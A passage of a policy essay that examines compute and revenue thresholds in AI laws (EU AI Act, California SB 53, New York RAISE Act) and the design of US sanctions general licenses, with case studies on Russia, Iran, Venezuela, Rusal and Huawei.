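Other exclusions in the Act depend on purpose. It does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, to models developed and used solely for scientific research, or to most research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Purpose is harder to check than a quantity of computation. In 1998, GAO found that inspectors visiting an exported computer could confirm where it was but not what its owner was doing with it. A ministry that buys a model for national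 security work is also unlikely to welcome an inspection of whether it uses the model only for that work.

Developers of open models get a partial exemption. If they publish a model's parameters under a free license, along with information about its design and use, they don't have to prepare most of the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the model's training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

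California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets its threshold ten times higher. The National Law Review explains that a "frontier developer" is any person that has trained or begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These companies must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly defines as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Frontier developers below the revenue threshold need only publish a simpler report on each model. The law sets no safety standard that a model has to meet, even for the large companies.

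Revenue is a sensible way to judge whether a company can afford a compliance department, but a poor way to judge what its models can do. A start-up can raise billions of dollars from investors and train a very large model before it has sold anything, and SB 53 would treat it as a small developer.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the laws of California and Illinois as measures on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The final act uses California's two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, but the version that the legislature passed in June 2025 was based on training cost. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* describes such a test, with a threshold of about $100 million, or $5 million for certain smaller models. In New York's bill, these smaller models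 were "distilled" ones, which a developer trains on the outputs of a larger model. Distillation passes on much of the larger model's ability for a fraction of the computation, so a compute threshold alone tends to miss distilled models.

The June 2025 version also exempted accredited colleges and universities to the extent that they were doing academic research. SB 53 has no such exception. This has made little difference in practice because universities do not have enough advanced chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, but it could matter later. Many large universities take in more than $500 million a year, so the revenue threshold would not exempt them. A company might also find it convenient to conduct a training run with an exempt partner.

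### Why a fixed number goes out of date

How quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated depends largely on how fast algorithms improve. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this rate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of ability. They then compared models of different sizes within three of Meta's LLaMA families, each built with the same methods, to estimate how much extra compute alone improves ability. They attributed the remaining improvement among leading models to better algorithms. Their central estimate is that the compute needed for a given ability falls about sixfold a year.

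If a model takes C FLOP to train today, an equally capable one takes C / g^t FLOP in t years, where g is the factor by which training efficiency improves each year. The table starts from a model that needs 10^26 FLOP.

| | Threefold gain a year | Sixfold | Ninefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP needed after one year | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
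| After three years | 3.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 | 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Time until it drops below 10^25 | 25 months | 15 months | 13 months |

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) relies on the threefold figure, which is an older estimate. Ho and colleagues got the ninefold figure when they tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones.

At the sixfold rate, a model just above the threshold in California's law would be matched two years later by one whose training compute was well below both that threshold and the one for Europe's presumption. A developer could train the later model in about a month on 1,000 H200s, the size of a single modest export order, if the chips ran continuously at peak speed.

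These rates are all uncertain. The estimates from the three LLaMA families range from no gain to fiftyfold a year, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that algorithms improve equally at every scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that this may be wrong because many innovations help large training runs a great deal and small ones hardly at all. In his hypothetical example, a technique makes a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient and a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient. If real techniques behave like this, small developers will gain capabilities more slowly than the table suggests. Distillation has the opposite effect, and Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their calculation.

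Recent evidence from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggests that the threshold already misses important models. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took under 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points to a clarification that the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. One reply observes that Anthropic's very strongest models could still have used more.

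So a law that defines a frontier model by 10^26 operations leaves out most of a leading company's models from the year the law took effect. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained even one model above the threshold, but SB 53 requires reports only for models above it. Many of the excluded models are probably still above the European threshold. backslashN concludes more broadly that plans to monitor only the largest computing clusters may fail because unmonitored ones will soon be big enough to matter.

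Businesses tend to worry about the opposite problem, that a fixed threshold will cover more companies as computation gets cheaper. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns clients that the law's scope could widen in this way. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, predicted in a post that a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces the post.

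Both problems are real, but they are growing at different rates. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computation per dollar improves by a factor of about 1.3 a year. At that rate, the price of a 10^25 FLOP run takes almost nine years to fall by 90%. The compute needed to match that run's capability falls by 90% in 15 months. Start-ups may also have more to spend, which would make Sacks's prediction come true sooner. A revenue threshold largely answers his objection because it exempts small companies whatever they train, but it does not address capable models that need less compute.

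The right response depends on the purpose of the threshold. If lawmakers want to cover every model above a certain level of danger, they should lower the threshold as algorithms improve. If they want to cover only the few leading companies, the threshold has to move with those companies, and Kaplan's disclosure suggests that compute has become a doubtful way to identify them. Purpose matters for export limits on chips too. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a developer using H20s, at 15% of the H200's speed, could make up the difference in about 13 months. Its rivals with H200s would have advanced by the same factor, so the limit would still preserve an American lead, but it would no longer keep the developer from reaching the capability that H200s originally made possible.

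An earlier draft of California's SB 53 let the state's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. An analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists the removal of that power among several changes made to meet opposition. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, and only the legislature can act on them. The first report is due by January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

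The 1990s suggest that regular review does not guarantee a good threshold. Computer limits were reviewed often, and every review raised them, because manufacturers wanted higher limits and few people outside government had much reason to resist. Lowering a training threshold is harder still, because it imposes duties on companies that had none before. There is now some pressure in that direction. In November 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), from the Governor of California, announced recommendations for baseline standards that all AI companies would have to follow. If "all" is meant literally, staying under 10^26 FLOP would no longer be enough to exempt a company from the law.

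### What thresholds do well

Lawmakers still have good reasons to use thresholds. SB 53 lists criteria for the state to consider when it revises the definitions, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces them. Under these criteria, a developer should be able to tell before training, if possible, whether the law covers it, and the test should be simple and verifiable by outsiders.

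Training compute does well on the first two. A developer has to plan its computing budget in advance, but it can test for dangerous abilities only once the model exists. Counting operations is also easier than judging whether a Chinese buyer was civilian, as exporters had to do in the 1990s. Compute does less well on the third quality than its supporters have assumed. Kaplan reports that public estimates of the compute behind Claude models have typically been too high. If outside experts cannot tell whether a well-known model was trained with more than 10^26 operations, a regulator will need the developer's own records.

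Thresholds also reduce work for officials and companies. When the computer limits went up in 1996, license applications fell from 459 a year to 125, and officials could in principle have spent the time they saved on the riskiest sales. The companies left out save even more, because they do not need lawyers to find out whether the rules apply to them. A regime that burdened every developer in order to monitor five or ten would soon lose much of its support.

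A threshold also leaves less room for favoritism than waivers and individual licenses do, because it treats all companies on the same side of it alike. Companies still lobby over the number. The legislature raised SB 53's revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million to address opponents' concerns. But that change appears in a public analysis of the bill, and it relieved every developer with revenue between the two figures, whether or not it had asked for the change.

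## General licenses in sanctions programs

A general license applies to anyone who meets its published terms, which is also the main advantage of a threshold, and it can carry conditions and an end date. American sanctions provide the longest record of such licenses. When OFAC "blocks" a person or company, it freezes their property that is in the United States or held by Americans, and forbids Americans to deal with them. The freeze extends to any company at least 50% owned by blocked persons. Such a broad ban would cover aid shipments, electricity bills and tankers already at sea, so OFAC often publishes general licenses on the same day as new sanctions. OFAC's list of licenses in force in early 2026 has more than 100 entries.

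### From drafting to use

OFAC can issue a general license without first asking for public comment, either by posting it on its website with immediate effect or by writing it into its regulations. OFAC's *General License No. 131J* (2026) shows the usual parts. The United States sanctioned Lukoil, a large Russian oil company, in October 2025 and wanted it to sell its foreign businesses, which belong to its subsidiary Lukoil International. But buyers could not negotiate without breaking the sanctions.

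The license allows whatever is "ordinarily incident and necessary" to negotiating a sale and to keeping the subsidiary running in the meantime. That phrase covers things like legal fees and bank transfers, but the user has to judge what counts as necessary. Any contract must depend on OFAC approving the sale separately. The license also has exclusions, such as a ban on sending money to anyone in Russia. It took effect on September 18, 2026, replacing the four-week-old version 131I, and expired on October 22.

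The letter at the end marks the version. The license had reached 131B in January 2026, so OFAC issued eight more versions in the next eight months. In October it extended this license and a related one until April 2027 (Lester and O'Kane, 2026, *US extends Lukoil general licenses until April 2027*). Users have to keep up with such changes, which can come in batches. On August 27, 2026, for example, OFAC reissued eight Venezuelan licenses. Mr. Sanctions used Anthropic's Claude to explain the differences in *Got Wite-Out?* (2026), a post on a specialist blog.

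Civil liability is strict, so OFAC can fine someone who misreads a license by honest mistake. In 2025 the maximum fine for most programs was about $378,000 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. Deliberate violations are crimes. Users must also keep records so that OFAC can check later whether a transaction qualified, and since March 2025 they have had to keep them for ten years. In Cuba, general licenses allow Americans to travel for certain purposes. Airbnb's payments company handled payments for guests traveling there for other reasons and did not keep all the required records, and in January 2022 it agreed to pay about $91,000.

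A cautious user can apply for a specific license instead, but then the general license has saved nobody any work.

### Aid licenses and overcompliance

In the 1990s a United Nations embargo on Iraq caused great civilian hardship, and many governments that had supported it lost confidence in broad sanctions. The Security Council turned to freezing the assets of named people and groups. But aid workers still have to deal with armed groups that control territory, or pay taxes to them. In 2021 the Taliban, a sanctioned group, took over Afghanistan, a country of about 40 million people. OFAC's list shows seven licenses for Afghanistan in the five months from September 2021, covering aid, food, family remittances and eventually dealings with the government itself.

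Resolution 2664, which the Security Council adopted on December 9, 2022, replaced this ad hoc approach with a standing humanitarian exemption from all UN asset freezes. The United States and Ireland led the drafting. Later that month, OFAC added or revised licenses in more than 30 sanctions programs, according to its *Supplemental Guidance for the Provision of Humanitarian Assistance* (2023). The licenses cover official US government business, the work of international organizations such as the UN, projects by nongovernmental organizations (NGOs), and food and medicine for the personal use of blocked individuals. The Treasury had argued in a 2021 review of its sanctions that such exemptions would show the world that legitimate aid "reflects American values".

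The NGO license is fairly generous. An organization may pay taxes, import duties and utility bills to a blocked person if its project requires them, but it may not knowingly send that person other money. OFAC says it does not focus enforcement on aid that ends up with a listed group without the organization's knowledge. Banks may rely on the information they ordinarily have about a customer, unless they know or have reason to know that a payment falls outside the license.

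Even so, many banks would rather not handle the payments. The law firm Steptoe explains that aid accounts bring in little money and a lot of regulatory work, so banks often turn them away and NGOs resort to cash. This refusal of lawful transactions is called overcompliance. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, an American association of nonprofits, about two-thirds of American nonprofits working abroad reported trouble with banks, and 42% said they had carried cash when they could not send money through a bank. The survey predates the new licenses, but Steptoe expected little improvement from them because their terms were as broad and vague as before.

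Suppose an aid group's account earns a bank $1,000 a year. If the bank thinks the chance of a $378,000 fine that year is more than about one in 380, it can expect to come out ahead by closing the account, even before paying anyone to check the transfers. The chance of a maximum fine for an honest mistake is probably much lower. But banks remember the $8.9 billion that BNP Paribas paid in 2014, even though that case involved deliberately hiding forbidden transactions. They also face no penalty for refusing a charity.

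An exemption can therefore be too weak as well as too wide. Wider wording alone would not help much, because the banks are unsure of the exemption's limits. Protecting users who make honest mistakes would help more. The NGO license partly does this for payments, by forbidding only those that the sender knows or has reason to know will reach a blocked person. Steptoe points out that the license for food and medicine has no such protection. The firm also found that OFAC was remarkably quick to answer NGOs that presented their requests well, which favors organizations that can afford a law firm.

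### When chewing gum counted as aid

In December 2010 the *New York Times* reported that OFAC had granted nearly 10,000 licenses over a decade for business with Iran and other blacklisted countries. Most came under a law from 2000 that exempted food and medicine from sanctions. The newspaper found that companies had used it to sell chewing gum, cigarettes, hot sauce and bodybuilding supplements.

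These were specific licenses, so an official had approved each one, but the definition of exempt food was flawed. Congress had tied the exemption to a list of agricultural products that the Agriculture Department kept for other purposes, and the list included beer and soda. An official applying it had little reason to ask whether anyone in Iran needed the product. Companies only had to meet the test in the rule, as NVIDIA did when it designed chips to fit the export limits, and in both cases the test did not measure what the rule was meant to control.

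It is less clear how much damage this did, but it probably hurt the sanctions' legitimacy more than their integrity. Products like hot sauce did not help Iran enrich uranium, and the number of licenses is a poor guide to the money involved, although the newspaper put the total trade in the billions of dollars. Stuart Levey, who ran the Treasury's sanctions work, thought that focusing on the exceptions missed the larger picture. Still, the United States was then pressing foreign companies to give up far more valuable business in Iran, and it was awkward to explain to them why American gum could be sold there.

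In 2011 OFAC issued a general license for most food sales to Iran, which it had previously reviewed one by one. This was sensible because the reviews had taken up officials' time and filtered out few sales.

### Russian energy payments, 2022 to 2025

On February 24, 2022, the day Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the United States sanctioned several of Russia's largest banks. It also issued General License 8, which let those banks continue to handle payments for energy, including oil, gas, coal, uranium and electricity, at every stage from extraction to purchase. The license was to last four months, but OFAC renewed it into 2025, as it had renewed its licenses for the Russian aluminum company Rusal a few years earlier.

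Supporters argued that European governments would not have joined the sanctions without it. The European Union bought about 45% of its imported gas and 27% of its imported oil from Russia in 2021, and all its members must agree to its sanctions. The EU's own sanctions decisions support the argument. When it cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the main messaging system for international payments, it spared Sberbank and Gazprombank because they handled energy payments. Later in 2022, Hungary agreed to an oil embargo only after the EU exempted oil that arrived by pipeline.

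The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air, a research group based in Finland, estimated that Russia earned €93 billion from fossil fuel exports in the first 100 days of the war, 61% of it from the EU. The Russian government's oil and gas revenue rose 28% in 2022, to 11.6 trillion rubles, helped by high prices that were partly due to fear of losing Russian supplies.

The license exempted nearly all of what the bank sanctions targeted if the United States meant to stop Russia's energy income, but a much smaller share if it meant to cut Russia off from loans, investment and other trade. American officials said from the first day that they did not want to interrupt the flow of energy, so the exemption was intentional.

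A better criticism is that General License 8 put no conditions on how Russia used the money. The United States could have required buyers to pay into restricted accounts that Russia could use only for approved purchases, as it had in earlier waivers for buyers of Iranian oil. Russia might have responded by withholding oil, and in 2022 Europe could not risk losing that supply. Governments instead restricted the price and volume of Russian oil sales. The EU banned most seaborne Russian crude in December 2022, and the G7 countries and their partners barred their companies from shipping or insuring Russian crude sold above $60 a barrel. Russia's oil and gas revenue fell by 24% in 2023, while the license was still in force.

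The license expired on March 12, 2025, nearly three years after its first end date. By then Europe needed it much less, since Russia's share of EU gas imports had dropped to about 19% in 2024. Some allies still depended on particular projects, which OFAC licensed separately. Its list from early 2026 includes licenses for Sakhalin-2, which supplies Japan with gas, and for a Russian-designed nuclear plant in Hungary. Narrowing a broad exemption to a few named projects as allies find alternatives is about as good an outcome as a sanctions regime can expect.

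### Venezuelan oil as a bargaining chip

In Venezuela, the United States used licenses to bargain with the sanctioned government. It issued General License 41 in November 2022, as talks resumed between President Nicolás Maduro and the opposition. Although called a general license, it named only one company, Chevron. Chevron could produce oil with PdVSA, Venezuela's blocked state oil company, and sell it to the United States, but it could not pay taxes or royalties to the Venezuelan government or dividends to PdVSA.

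General License 44 went much further, opening Venezuela's oil and gas sector to most transactions, including new investment. OFAC issued it in October 2023, after Maduro's government and the opposition agreed on terms for a presidential election. The license lasted six months, and Washington warned that it would withdraw the relief if the government did not let barred candidates run. In January 2024 Venezuela's highest court upheld a ban on María Corina Machado, the leading opposition candidate. In April OFAC replaced the license with one that gave companies 45 days to wind down their business.

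The United States carried out its threat to end the exemption, which governments often fail to do, but it did not get the election it wanted. The authorities declared Maduro the winner in July 2024 without publishing the detailed results. Maduro evidently valued staying in power more than six months of easier oil sales. The short term may also have weakened the offer, since few companies will drill wells under a license that expires so soon.

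Chevron's General License 41 remained in force after the restrictions of 2024. The Trump administration ended it in the spring of 2025, then gave the company a new specific license that July. The government had published License 41 but did not publish its replacement, so the public could no longer see the terms under which Chevron produced about a quarter of Venezuela's oil.

After American forces seized Maduro in January 2026, new general licenses let Chevron, BP, Shell, Eni and Repsol resume work in Venezuela, according to The Middle East Observer's *US Licenses Chevron, BP, Shell, Eni and Repsol to Resume Operations* (2026). Martinez (2026) notes in *Venezuela Sanctions Explained* that PdVSA nevertheless remained blocked in November. The ban is still law, and the licenses determine which trade is allowed.

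OFAC's *General License No. 46E*, which covers oil exports, has the conditions that General License 8 lacked. Only companies organized in the United States by January 29, 2025 may use it, which keeps out firms set up just to use the license. Apart from local taxes, permits and fees, payments to blocked persons must go into accounts that the US Treasury designates. The license excludes deals with people or companies in Russia, Iran, North Korea or Cuba, and with Chinese-controlled companies in Venezuela or the United States. Anyone who sells the oil to a third country must report the parties, quantities, values and destinations, so officials can total much of the oil sold under the license.

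### Emergency oil licenses in 2026

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran in February 2026, and Iran responded by blocking the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil and gas. Prices soared, and the US government began issuing exemptions for oil from countries under US sanctions.

Russia benefited first, when OFAC issued a 30-day license in March for Russian oil already at sea. The Moscow Times' *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time* (2026) reports that the government extended it in April and May and let it lapse on June 17, a day after President Trump said that oil was flowing through the strait again. Limiting a license to cargoes already at sea caps the quantity of oil only if officials keep the same loading cutoff each time they renew it.

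Five days later, the Treasury issued a much broader license for Iran, General License X, which allowed the production, sale and delivery of Iranian oil until August 21, along with shipping, insurance and payments to Iran in dollars. *Trump Treasury Issues Sweeping Iran Oil Waiver* (Schuler, 2026) reports that Iran had promised free passage through the strait and access for nuclear inspectors. Iran had exported about 36 million barrels since June 15, so the oil had started moving a week before the license.

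Few new buyers for Iranian oil appeared after the US waiver. Gnana (2026), in *US waiver throws Iran oil exports a lifeline after five-year low*, found that China was still the only major customer. Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, reported in *Bessent Says Iran Oil Sales Still Limited Despite US Waiver* (2026) that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said others feared the consequences of buying. Bessent had an interest in playing down the relief, but his explanation is plausible because oil traders, like banks, hesitate to rely on a permission that may not last.

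They were right to hesitate, because the Treasury revoked the license on July 7, after 15 days. Deccan Chronicle's *US Revokes License that Authorized Sale of Iranian Oil* (2026) places the decision hours after the British military reported that projectiles had struck three tankers in the strait. The Treasury later stated in *Operation Economic Outcast Targets Corrupt Regime Insiders Exploiting Iran's Oil Sector* that no Iranian oil was on the water outside the American blockade. Revocation helped stop the trade, but much of the effect came from the naval blockade.

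OFAC issued another license for Russia in October. *General License No. 135* (2026) allows trade in Russian diesel, including imports into the United States, until April 7, 2027. It covers all transactions "related to" the trade, which is looser than the usual "ordinarily incident and necessary". Its one exclusion stops American banks from debiting accounts of Russia's central bank, finance ministry and sovereign wealth fund. The license sets no limit on volume, though Trump spoke of up to 4.8 million tonnes, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Lifts Sanctions on Russian Diesel for Six Months After Trump-Putin Call*. That tonnage would bring in about $3.6 billion at $100 a barrel.

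Anderson (2026), in *Dissecting Trump’s Deal for Russian Diesel*, attributes the decision to fuel prices before the midterm elections. Within days, senators from both parties asked Trump to reverse it. The EU and Britain kept their own bans on Russian diesel. The exemption put Washington at odds with its allies, unlike the 2022 exemption for Russian energy, which had helped hold them together.

### The six questions applied

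The question of who decides has nearly the same answer for all of these licenses, while the answers to the other five questions vary much more. Congress defined the food and medicine exemption, but the executive branch wrote the other licenses and could withdraw them without anyone else's approval.

| License | How much does it let through? | On what conditions? | For how long? | Who can see it? | Can it be undone? |
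|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanitarian licenses, 2022 | Most aid on paper, less in practice | No other knowing payments to blocked persons beyond taxes, fees and utilities | No fixed end | Anyone can read the terms | Yes, at a high human cost |
| Food and medicine licenses, 2000s | Most of the nearly 10,000 licenses that the *New York Times* counted | The product is on a list | Limited terms | Few people before 2010 | Yes, for future sales |
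| General License 8, Russian energy | Nearly all energy payments through the listed banks | Almost none on how Russia used the money | Four months, extended to three years | Anyone can read the terms and follow trade data | Only for future payments |
| General License 44, Venezuela | Most oil and gas business | Progress toward an election | Six months | Anyone can read the terms | Yes, with 45 days to wind down |
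| General License 46E, Venezuela | Oil sold through established American companies | Controlled accounts, excluded partners, reports | No fixed end | Anyone can read the terms; officials receive the reports | Yes, for future sales |
| General License X, Iran | All Iranian oil, though few new buyers came | Open shipping and nuclear inspections | 60 days, cut to 15 | Anyone can read the terms; trackers count tankers | Yes, with a blockade |
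| General License 135, Russian diesel | Any quantity of diesel | One bar on certain state accounts | Six months | Anyone can read the terms | Only for future sales |

License 46E has the tightest conditions and License 135 the loosest, although OFAC wrote both within months of each other. OFAC clearly knows how to write a tight license, so a loose one reflects a political choice. The office withdrew licenses fastest when the breach was obvious. A damaged tanker needed no interpretation, but the response to the ban on Machado took nearly three months.

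Revoking an oil license stops the next cargo, and the sanctioned government soon needs another sale. Chips already delivered keep working after a license ends, so revoking a chip license would give the United States much less leverage over the buyer.

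## Temporary licenses that are repeatedly renewed

Officials often extend temporary licenses. General License 8, for Russian energy payments, had a four-month term but lasted three years. They do this even with wind-down licenses, which let companies keep dealing with a newly sanctioned firm for a short time so that they can finish or cancel their contracts.

Without a wind-down license, a sudden ban does much of its harm to people who had nothing to do with the reason for it. A factory that has paid for metal still at sea cannot take delivery, and a foreign plant belonging to the sanctioned firm may be unable to buy fuel or pay its workers. A wind-down license normally covers only contracts that existed before the ban, and the ban applies in full once the license expires.

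### How renewal changes what companies expect

Companies prepare for the end of a license only if they think it will really end. Suppose a manufacturer can switch to another supplier now for $10 million, or wait and lose $40 million if the license ends before it has switched. It should switch now if it thinks the chance of that loss is more than 25%.

Before the first deadline, the manufacturer has no record of renewals and might put the chance that the license will end at one in two. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating chances from a short record, puts it at 1 / (n + 2) after n renewals and no endings. The chance falls to one in three after one renewal, one in four after two and one in five after three, by which time the manufacturer has stopped preparing for the license to end.

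If most companies reason this way, letting the license lapse will do about as much damage as a ban would have done at the start, which gives officials a good reason to renew it again.

### Rusal, 2018 to 2019

On April 6, 2018, OFAC sanctioned seven Russian businessmen and 12 companies that they owned or controlled. One of the men, Oleg Deripaska, held about 70% of En+. En+ controlled Rusal, which supplied about 6% of the world's aluminum, according to Mining Weekly's *Sanctions fallout upends metals as aluminum, nickel burst higher* (2018). On April 19 aluminum reached $2,718 a tonne, 38% above its price before the sanctions, which was $1,967 according to Mining Journal.

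OFAC had given Rusal's American customers until June 5 to wind down their business with the company, but they had to pay anything they owed it into blocked accounts. On April 23, 17 days after imposing the sanctions, OFAC issued General License 14, which ran until October. As the law firm blog Cleary Trade Watch (2018) explains, the new license also ended the requirement to use blocked accounts, so Rusal could collect its money. Foreign companies could do the same business without risking sanctions themselves, according to CM Trade Law's *RUSAL receives extended general license from OFAC* (2018). Aluminum prices fell by more than 7.5% on the day the license was issued.

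The license covered "maintenance or wind down" of existing contracts. Because it allowed maintenance, the company could keep operating and its customers did not have to start ending their contracts. OFAC's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) gives the dates of all six versions.

| Version | Issued | End date | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | April 23, 2018 | October 23, 2018 | 140 days beyond the original June 5 deadline |
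| 14A | September 21, 2018 | November 12, 2018 | 20 days |
| 14B | October 12, 2018 | December 12, 2018 | 30 days |
| 14C | November 9, 2018 | January 7, 2019 | 26 days |
| 14D | December 7, 2018 | January 21, 2019 | 14 days |
| 14E | January 16, 2019 | January 28, 2019 | 7 days |

OFAC issued the first four extensions about a month before the license would have lapsed, which gave customers some notice. In September the U.S. Treasury (2018) explained that it needed time to review ownership changes that En+ and Rusal had proposed. The October deadline fell just before the midterm elections, when the administration would least want the talks to collapse, according to a commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2018), a think tank. Moving the deadline to November took that leverage away from the Russian side.

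In a December letter to Congress, published by the U.S. Treasury (2018), OFAC said it had reached a deal. Deripaska's stake in En+ would fall to 44.95%, and he could vote no more than 35% of its shares. Some of his shares would go to VTB, a Russian state bank that held them as collateral, and some to a charitable foundation. The commodities company Glencore would swap its Rusal shares for a stake in En+. Deripaska would receive no cash for the shares he gave up, and any future dividends would go into a blocked account. Eight of the 12 directors of En+ would have no ties to him. The companies would certify their compliance every month and send OFAC their board minutes, and OFAC could sanction them again if they broke the terms.

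Congress had 30 days to reject the deal. The House voted 362 to 53 against lifting the sanctions. In the Senate, 57 members wanted to block the deal, but they needed 60 votes. OFAC lifted the sanctions on the companies on January 27, 2019, a day before the last license expired, but kept them on Deripaska.

### What the Rusal licenses achieved

Defenders of the deal say OFAC got what it wanted. In *The RUSAL deal*, written for the Atlantic Council, O'Toole argued that the terms removed Deripaska's influence and kept him from profiting from the sale of his shares, and urged Congress to approve them. Sanctions had already cost him a great deal. Hudson and Whalen (2018), citing Forbes in *Too big to sanction?*, reported that his fortune had dropped from $6.7 billion to $3.4 billion.

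Critics noted that VTB was itself under American sanctions, but the deal largely addressed this by giving the votes on VTB's shares to an independent third party. Hess (2019) argued in *Lessons Learned From Deripaska's Sanctions Deal* that the Treasury had failed to reach the goals it set in April, and this criticism is harder to answer. The Treasury had announced the sanctions as a response to Russian aggression and election interference. By December, it described the aim for these companies as reducing Deripaska's ownership and ending his control. The deal met that narrower aim fairly well but did nothing visible to counter Russian aggression or election interference.

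Some of the harm to bystanders was also permanent. GlobalCapital's *Rusal sanctions are still working, even as they go* reports that American investors had to sell Rusal's bonds at about 40% of face value, mostly to Russian buyers, before the price recovered to nearly 90%. A deadline that forces many investors to sell at once can enrich the people a government is trying to isolate.

The German Marshall Fund's *Deripaska, EN+, and Rusal* calls the outcome "something of a draw", which seems about right. The Treasury's retreat in April showed that it was not willing to accept the consequences of enforcing a full ban on Rusal. But it still got a change of ownership in return for lifting the ban, probably because the companies could not be sure it would keep renewing the license.

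Deripaska also owned the Russian vehicle maker GAZ, which OFAC sanctioned on the same day as Rusal and gave a similar license. GAZ mattered much less to world markets but kept its licenses for four years, so Rusal's size may not be what protected it. The Federal Register's *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 15 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) lists 11 versions of the GAZ license up to December 2020, the last of which ran for 13 months. GAZ's extensions eventually got much longer, while Rusal's got shorter.

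The GAZ licenses also got broader. According to Steptoe's *OFAC authorizes additional activities involving GAZ Group*, the July 2020 version allowed new business in making and selling vehicles, although OFAC had disclosed no change in Deripaska's ownership or control. In return, one version of the license required GAZ to certify every month that it was not acting for Deripaska, and to report every quarter on its joint ventures and larger loans. These conditions for renewal were a small burden for a company with more than 40,000 employees.

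The licenses ended on May 25, 2022, three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Interfax's *U.S. sanctions against GAZ Group go into effect May 25* (2022) reports that Deripaska had hoped to bring in a foreign investor, possibly Volkswagen, but the Russian authorities never agreed to a deal. Without their consent, GAZ could not meet OFAC's goal, however many times the licenses were extended.

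### Huawei's temporary license

BIS faced a similar problem in May 2019, when it put Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, on its Entity List, which meant that American suppliers needed a license to send it goods. Many small phone companies in rural America ran their networks on Huawei equipment and would have lost access to repairs and software updates, so BIS issued a 90-day temporary general license.

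The license let companies support existing networks and phones and share information about security flaws, but it did not let suppliers sell Huawei parts for new products. BIS extended it in August and November 2019 and in February, March and May 2020. With the May extension, BIS warned users to prepare for the license to end. It let the license expire on August 13, 2020, by which time a license first issued for three months had lasted almost 15. BIS kept only a small permission for security research and fixes to existing networks.

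A company that judged only by past renewals would have put the chance that the license would end that August at one in seven, but the warning in May was better evidence. Rural carriers had not finished replacing their equipment, and Congress did not provide $1.9 billion to help them until December. BIS was evidently willing to end the license before the carriers were ready, probably because the disruption would be small compared with the threatened closures of Rusal's plants.

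### Specific licenses for Huawei and SMIC

Suppliers could still apply for specific licenses to sell to Huawei, and these covered far more trade. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 of them, worth about $61 billion. It also approved 188 licenses worth about $42 billion for suppliers of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which BIS added to the Entity List in December 2020. The public learned these figures only because the House Foreign Affairs Committee released them in October 2021.

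These sums are much larger than the sales that followed. A license caps what a supplier may ship, usually over four years, so suppliers have an incentive to ask for more than they expect to sell. The buyer may order less or choose another supplier, and several suppliers may hold licenses to compete for the same order. By one estimate reported at the time, exporters use about half of the licenses they get.

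These figures can be misleading because they are so large relative to the buyers. Huawei said it bought $18.7 billion of goods from American suppliers in all of 2019, so less than six months of approvals came to more than three times that amount. SMIC's entire revenue in 2020 was about $3.9 billion, so it could not have paid for $42 billion of equipment and materials in one year, and probably not in four.

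The exempted share depends on what suppliers shipped, so it cannot be calculated from the value of approved licenses. BIS used its discretion to end the published license that helped rural phone companies while confidentially approving much larger sales to Huawei. In May 2024 it revoked some of those confidential licenses, including ones that let Intel and Qualcomm sell laptop and phone chips to Huawei.

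### Annual licenses for Korean-owned plants in China

Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory chip makers, have plants in China that depend on American equipment. When the United States restricted exports of chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, it first exempted these plants for a year. In 2023 it made the exemption open-ended by approving both companies as validated end users.

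The Commerce Department withdrew that status in 2025, calling it a "Biden-era loophole". Annual licenses with quantity limits replaced it, according to AsiaOne's *SK Hynix's New York chip plans hit snag over US restrictions* (2026). The department said in August 2025 that it would let the plants keep operating but did not intend to license upgrades or expansion.

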